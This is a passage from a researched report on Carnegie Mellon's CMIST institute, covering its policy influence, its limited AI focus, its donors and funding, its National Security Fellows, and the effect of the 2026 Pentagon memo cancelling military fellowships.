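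The firebreak also depends on the cheap parts being as simple as they look. Benich and colleagues report that investigators have repeatedly found undocumented radios in Chinese-made equipment, including batteries and inverters. They think careless inventory management is a more likely cause than espionage. Either way, a buyer cannot know that a component belongs in Tier 3 without inspecting it, so the firebreak relies heavily on that tier's testing requirement. Benich and colleagues chose batteries and panels as especially clear cases and acknowledge that others are harder.

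### Who has listened

*Powering the Future* (Regan, 2026) makes the fullest case for the institute's influence. Regan writes that the "Moneyball" framework has circulated widely in the executive branch, Congress, allied embassies and industry, that the launch drew hundreds of participants and viewers, and that the authors receive steady requests for briefings. Regan is CMIST's head of marketing and names no official who used the framework.

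The article opens with President Trump's executive order of August 2026, which declared the security of the bulk-power system (the large power plants and high-voltage lines) a national emergency. Regan doesn't claim that CMIST inspired the order. That would be hard to support, because the authors had warned against treating the whole supply chain as an emergency and had said that much of the new risk lay outside the bulk system.

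FDD's records confirm the partnership but are not independent of it. FDD's *The Electrotech Stack at Risk* (2026) advertised the joint launch on May 28, with Krejsa as moderator. Jim Langevin, a former congressman, and Tom Fanning, a former head of the utility Southern Company, wrote the paper's admiring foreword. Both sit on the advisory board of the FDD center that worked on the paper.

On December 2, 2025, Krejsa testified about threats to the grid before the energy subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The written statement, Krejsa (2025), in *Securing America’s Energy Infrastructure*, repeats word for word much of "Securing the Race for AI", a CMIST paper published months earlier. It makes small updates, such as adding a newer Chinese AI model to a list of examples, and presents the paper's recommendations as things the committee "should consider". The invitation to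 testify doesn't show that the committee took the advice, and no law, regulation or purchasing rule that adopts a CMIST proposal has been found.

### How much of the work concerns AI

AI comes up often at CMIST, usually as an outside influence on security through its electricity use, its fragile supply chains and its effect on how armies fight. The institute's three speaker series have the same emphasis. Scientists & Strategists pairs technology with international politics. In 2026 it hosted Chris Miller on the supply of AI chips, and CMIST (2026) advertised an October talk on autonomous weapons by Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force. Conversations with Senior Leaders is mostly about careers in government and the armed forces.

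Lawfully Speaking, the series on law and ethics, has dealt most closely with how governments should control AI. Deeks spoke there in March 2026 about holding officials to account when both the AI and the national security work are hidden from the public. In October Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general who teaches law at Duke, argued that the laws of war should rest on broad principles instead of separate rules for each new weapon. Fixter reports his view that commanders cannot pass the blame for a bad targeting decision to a machine. These talks show that CMIST can bring serious people to campus, though the ideas are the speakers' own.

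The faculty's own research is more varied and often has little to do with AI. Hannah Bailey studies how authoritarian governments use digital propaganda, Daniel Silverman has written a book on misinformation in war zones, and Jonathan Cervas works on American elections.

None of the five white papers CMIST published between January 2025 and May 2026 is a study of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. "Agents of Change" comes closest because it calls for protocols to govern agents, but its recommendations are about infrastructure, standards and economics. The institute is more connected to AI security, the protection of AI systems from theft, attack and misuse. Scott, one of the fellows who joined in August 2026, works on the security of the most advanced models. Some affiliates may work in their own departments on making AI systems reliable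 or fair, but CMIST has not published a technical program of that kind.

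## Funding and the military fellowships: what outside records show

No public budget for CMIST has come to light, so its total income and the shares from the university, private donors and the government are unknown. The institute's annual report is the most likely place to find these figures. The CMIST homepage still featured the 2024–25 edition in December 2026. There are also scattered records of individual gifts, more to IPS than to CMIST, and a Pentagon list that gives a figure for the military fellowships at Carnegie Mellon.

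### Donors to IPS

The longest list of IPS donors is in the February 2018 announcement of its university-wide status. In it, Carnegie Mellon University thanked the Bradley, Hewlett and Scaife foundations, along with Glen and Diane Meakem, who had given an endowment. Bradley and Scaife are associated with conservative causes, Hewlett much less so. The university also mentioned unnamed "other donors", but it gave no amounts and did not separate gifts to IPS from gifts to its two centers.

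Only Hewlett's support comes with a figure. The Hewlett Foundation's *For Support Of The Institute For Politics And Strategy* (2021), an entry in its grants database, shows $350,000 awarded on February 9, 2021, for a term of 24 months. The money came from the foundation's cyber program and was for general support, with four listed uses:

- cybersecurity education across disciplines, including scholarships for under-represented minority students
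- applied research on cyber policy
- fellowships
- other programming and events

The grant of $175,000 a year could have paid for a few people but not an institute. It matters more because it shows that an outside funder was paying IPS to work on technology and security nearly two years before Cronin arrived. This is firmer evidence of IPS's interest in the subject than the university's publicity.

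Two more Hewlett grants went to the Institute for Strategic Analysis, the joint venture that handled consulting for defense and intelligence officials. The Hewlett Foundation describes both in almost identical words. They paid for meetings between senior National Security Agency officials and cybersecurity experts from universities, think tanks and civil society. They also funded one-day courses on new research for senior officials and Carnegie Mellon's first interdisciplinary cybersecurity course within the social sciences. The entries are undated, but at least one grant probably predates 2018, since the university was already thanking Hewlett by then.

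According to the August 2020 memo from Carnegie Mellon University, which names no donor, gifts for the general support of IPS funded the Grenell fellowship. The director decides how to spend such gifts, so the memo is not evidence that any donor asked for the appointment or knew about it. Hewlett's $350,000 cannot have been among those gifts, because the foundation awarded it six months after the memo.

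Listing these donors as supporters of CMIST would be a mistake. Hewlett's 24-month grant ended in February 2023, a month after Cronin arrived and six months before the provost announced the new institute. Some donors may also have been backing Skinner more than the unit. She was Taube Professor of International Relations and Politics at Carnegie Mellon by 2018 and took a chair with the same title at Pepperdine in 2022, which suggests that the donor's support moved with her. The Meakem endowment is the most likely to have passed to CMIST, since endowments are usually permanent and CMIST inherited most of what IPS had, but no record shows who spends the income today.

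### What pays for CMIST

The best-documented gifts connected to CMIST support students and predate both institutes. Cynthia Friedman, a Carnegie Mellon trustee, endowed internships in Washington in memory of her husband Milton, an alumnus. *Carnegie Mellon University Announces 2006 Friedman Fellowship Winners* (Carnegie Mellon Today, 2006) dates the endowment to 1999, and the first fellowships followed in 2000. By 2023 they had supported more than 300 students, according to *A Seat at the Table* (Marcellus and Regan, 2023). The maximum summer grant was $2,000 in 2006 and is now $5,000.

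CMIST also administers a smaller fund, the J. Steele Gow Political Internship Fund, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Summer Internship Support* describes alongside the Friedman awards. The Pittsburgh Foundation holds the fund, which was set up in 1965 and offers up to $5,000 to undergraduates from western Pennsylvania. They can work for members of Congress from the region, the executive branch or the national offices of the political parties.

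Both funds help students take unpaid or low-paid internships. Friedman fellows can come from any part of the university, so the awards are not really income for CMIST, and neither fund pays for CMIST's research. The homepage also advertises a "fully funded" Friedman Trek, a visit to Washington institutions for undergraduates. The name suggests that the same family pays for the trip, but the homepage does not name the funder.

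Tuition is probably a much larger source of money, since CMIST teaches three undergraduate majors and two master's degrees. However, students pay the university, and Carnegie Mellon has not published the internal arrangement that determines how much of their tuition reaches CMIST. The Washington Semester Program costs students roughly the same as a semester in Pittsburgh, but that price doesn't show how much CMIST receives.

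Named professorships, such as Cronin's and Fischhoff's, are another possible source of funding. They often come with an endowment, but an outsider can't tell from the title whether it covers a whole salary or a small part of one. Any money attached to Fischhoff's chair may go to his other department instead of CMIST.

No project grant made directly to CMIST has turned up. That is weak evidence that it has none, because foundations generally make grants to the university as the legal entity. Hewlett's database, for example, lists the grantee as "Carnegie Mellon University" and mentions IPS only in the title and description. A grant for one of CMIST's professors could easily be listed under the university's name, or under another department's if the project is shared.

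A complete list of grants would show what donors agreed to pay for, but not whether they influenced the research. A foundation may choose a scholar because it already likes the scholar's views, in which case its money may affect how much the scholar publishes without changing the scholar's arguments. To tell whether a donor influenced the work, someone would need to know what the scholar planned before receiving the money and whether the donor saw or changed the drafts. General support makes this harder because, although it gives a donor less control over any single project, it also hides which projects the donor's money paid for.

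### Officers who come for a year

The armed forces support CMIST with serving officers, called National Security Fellows, rather than with money. Each fellow spends an academic year doing research, working with faculty and meeting students. For most, the year replaces a war college, the usual school for officers who may go on to senior command. The Pentagon calls this a Senior Service College fellowship.

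The military services choose the officers. The U.S. Army War College's *Army War College Fellows* lists Army fellows in 54 programs worldwide, at universities, think tanks, government agencies and companies, each following an individual study plan. The U.S. Coast Guard uses a selection panel, and its *AY24 Senior Education and Fellowship Panel (SEFP) Phase II Results* (2023) shows that one officer, Matthew S. Austin, received the "Carnegie Mellon University Fellowship" for 2024–25. Officers in these programs must serve at least three months of active duty for every month of education, so a ten-month fellowship requires at least two and a half more years in uniform. Because the fellows stay on active duty, CMIST gains experienced staff whose salaries it presumably doesn't pay. It is not known whether the services also pay the university a fee.

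CMIST's dated announcements give the last two groups before the Pentagon's decision.

| Service | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Michael Duval | Glen Nettrour |
| Air Force | Ronisha Carter | Gabrielle Nesburg |
| Navy | Heather Thomas | none |
| Coast Guard | M. Scott Austin | Bryan Kilcoin |

The first column comes from Handrinos (2024), a student writer at CMIST, and the second from Regan's *Meet the New Faces of CMIST* (2025). Handrinos also introduced Nick Albarracin, an enlisted Navy bomb-disposal specialist who helped with project planning, but Albarracin came through a separate Pentagon program, Warrior Care.

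Several fellows had technical backgrounds. Carter had worked on data and AI strategy for the Air Force, and Nesburg was a cyber warfare officer who had used AI in military intelligence. Kilcoin studied the security risks of automation in American ports. *Autonomous Drone Strategy from a CMIST National Security Fellow* (Weingartner, 2026) gives the fullest description of a fellow's year. Its subject is Nettrour, an Army communications officer who had commanded a signal battalion in Alaska.

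Nettrour worked on drone swarms in large-scale combat with two other Army War College fellows, Justin Belford and Kent Monas, who were based at Heinz College. Military drones now usually need one pilot each. The three officers studied onboard computing, communications and machine decision-making together to learn what would have to improve before one person could control many drones while an enemy tried to stop them. Wennie Tabib, who runs a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, supervised Nettrour's research. Nettrour also gave a guest lecture on U.S.-Japan cybersecurity in a CMIST course.

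This project is one of the better examples of the "Team of Teams" in practice, since it joined CMIST, Heinz College and a robotics laboratory. It also shows why a list of fellows is poor evidence of military influence. Tabib told Weingartner that the research would "meet the Army's needs", which is what one would expect from an Army officer on an Army fellowship. But this doesn't mean that CMIST's permanent faculty chose different subjects or reached different conclusions because Nettrour was there.

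### The Pentagon memo of February 2026

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo, *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values*, that cancelled 93 Senior Service College fellowships at 22 institutions, starting with the 2026–27 academic year. Harvard lost the most, 21, and Carnegie Mellon lost five. The cancellations also affected think tanks such as Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations. Officers already enrolled could finish their year.

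Hegseth wrote that officers should learn to think critically, "free of bias and influence", and should concentrate on core questions of national security strategy. He said the department would stop investing in institutions that fail to sharpen "warfighting capabilities" or that undermine the values officers swear to defend. In a video the same day, he called elite universities "factories of anti-American resentment and military disdain". Blackman (2026) pointed out in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ’03 Axes Military Fellowship at ‘Elite Colleges’* that the video also suggested a ban on all military attendance at such universities, but the memo covered only the fellowships.

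The memo contains no charge specific to Carnegie Mellon. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration removes Penn from list of colleges* noted that Hegseth gave no examples of bias or misconduct at any of the 22. The closest the memo comes to a standard is a note under its list of 21 possible replacements, which lists their qualities as intellectual freedom, few relationships with adversaries, graduate programs in security or public policy, and "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". The first and last criteria conflict, since a university that protects intellectual freedom can't promise that its professors won't criticize the Pentagon. Carnegie Mellon has the graduate programs, but it is unclear which of the other criteria it failed, if any.

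University spokesman Chuck Carney told Aiken, in *Pentagon to cancel military fellowships at Carnegie Mellon*, that he expected a limited impact because the decision did not affect officer training for undergraduates, graduate degrees, training programs, veterans' benefits, research or cooperative agreements. He said the university's graduate and executive courses engage more than 1,300 senior officers. Carnegie Mellon also hosts the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, which did not immediately answer when Ma (2026), in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools*, asked what the order meant for it.

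Carney was probably right about the university as a whole, but the loss is proportionally much larger for CMIST because its fellows program had only three or four officers a year.

Scholars at other universities argued that the military would lose as well. Jacob Shapiro, a Navy veteran who brought the fellowship to Princeton, told Blackman that it builds networks with civilian leaders and allied officers that later help the armed forces. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke who advised George W. Bush's White House, said officers think better after hearing arguments against what the military is inclined to do. A Princeton graduate with a military background partly supported Hegseth, describing the campus as hostile to ideas from battlefield experience. None of the three was talking about Carnegie Mellon. Nettrour's year there fits Shapiro's and Feaver's accounts better than the graduate's,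 but the description of that year comes from an article CMIST published about its own program.

The Pentagon has since moved some fellowships to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) and Virginia Tech, according to The College Fix's *Department of War taps Virginia Tech, UNC Chapel Hill*. UNC's provost said the officers would contribute to work on artificial intelligence, public policy and global security, which is close to what CMIST offered them.

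### How many of the five places were at CMIST

Not all five fellows in the memo were at CMIST. The memo counts students by university, and Belford and Monas were at Heinz College in 2025–26. Together with the three officers at CMIST, they make five known fellows at Carnegie Mellon, the same number as in the memo. The Pentagon may have been counting that year's fellows, including Kilcoin of the Coast Guard. Or it may have left out the Coast Guard and counted the Navy place that Thomas had held the year before. Either way, CMIST would have had three of the five, but this is an estimate because other fellows may have been elsewhere on campus.

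In peacetime the Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon, and it selects its own fellows. Hegseth's order applies to "all DoW personnel", so the Coast Guard's place at CMIST most likely fell outside it, even if the Pentagon included that place in the total. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Selection of Nominees for the 2026-2027 MIT Seminar XXI Program* (2026), dated April, shows that the service was still willing to send people to at least one university on the list two months after the memo. This is only weak evidence that the order didn't cover the Coast Guard, because Seminar XXI is a separate program for officers, officials and executives and not one of the cancelled fellowships.

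The fall from four fellows to three came before the memo and had nothing to do with it. If the order took effect as written, a larger drop came in autumn 2026, when the Army, Navy and Air Force could no longer send fellows. Of the four services, only the Coast Guard still could, so CMIST would have gone from three fellows to at most one, unless the Coast Guard sent more than its usual single officer. No list of CMIST's 2026–27 fellows has turned up to confirm the number.
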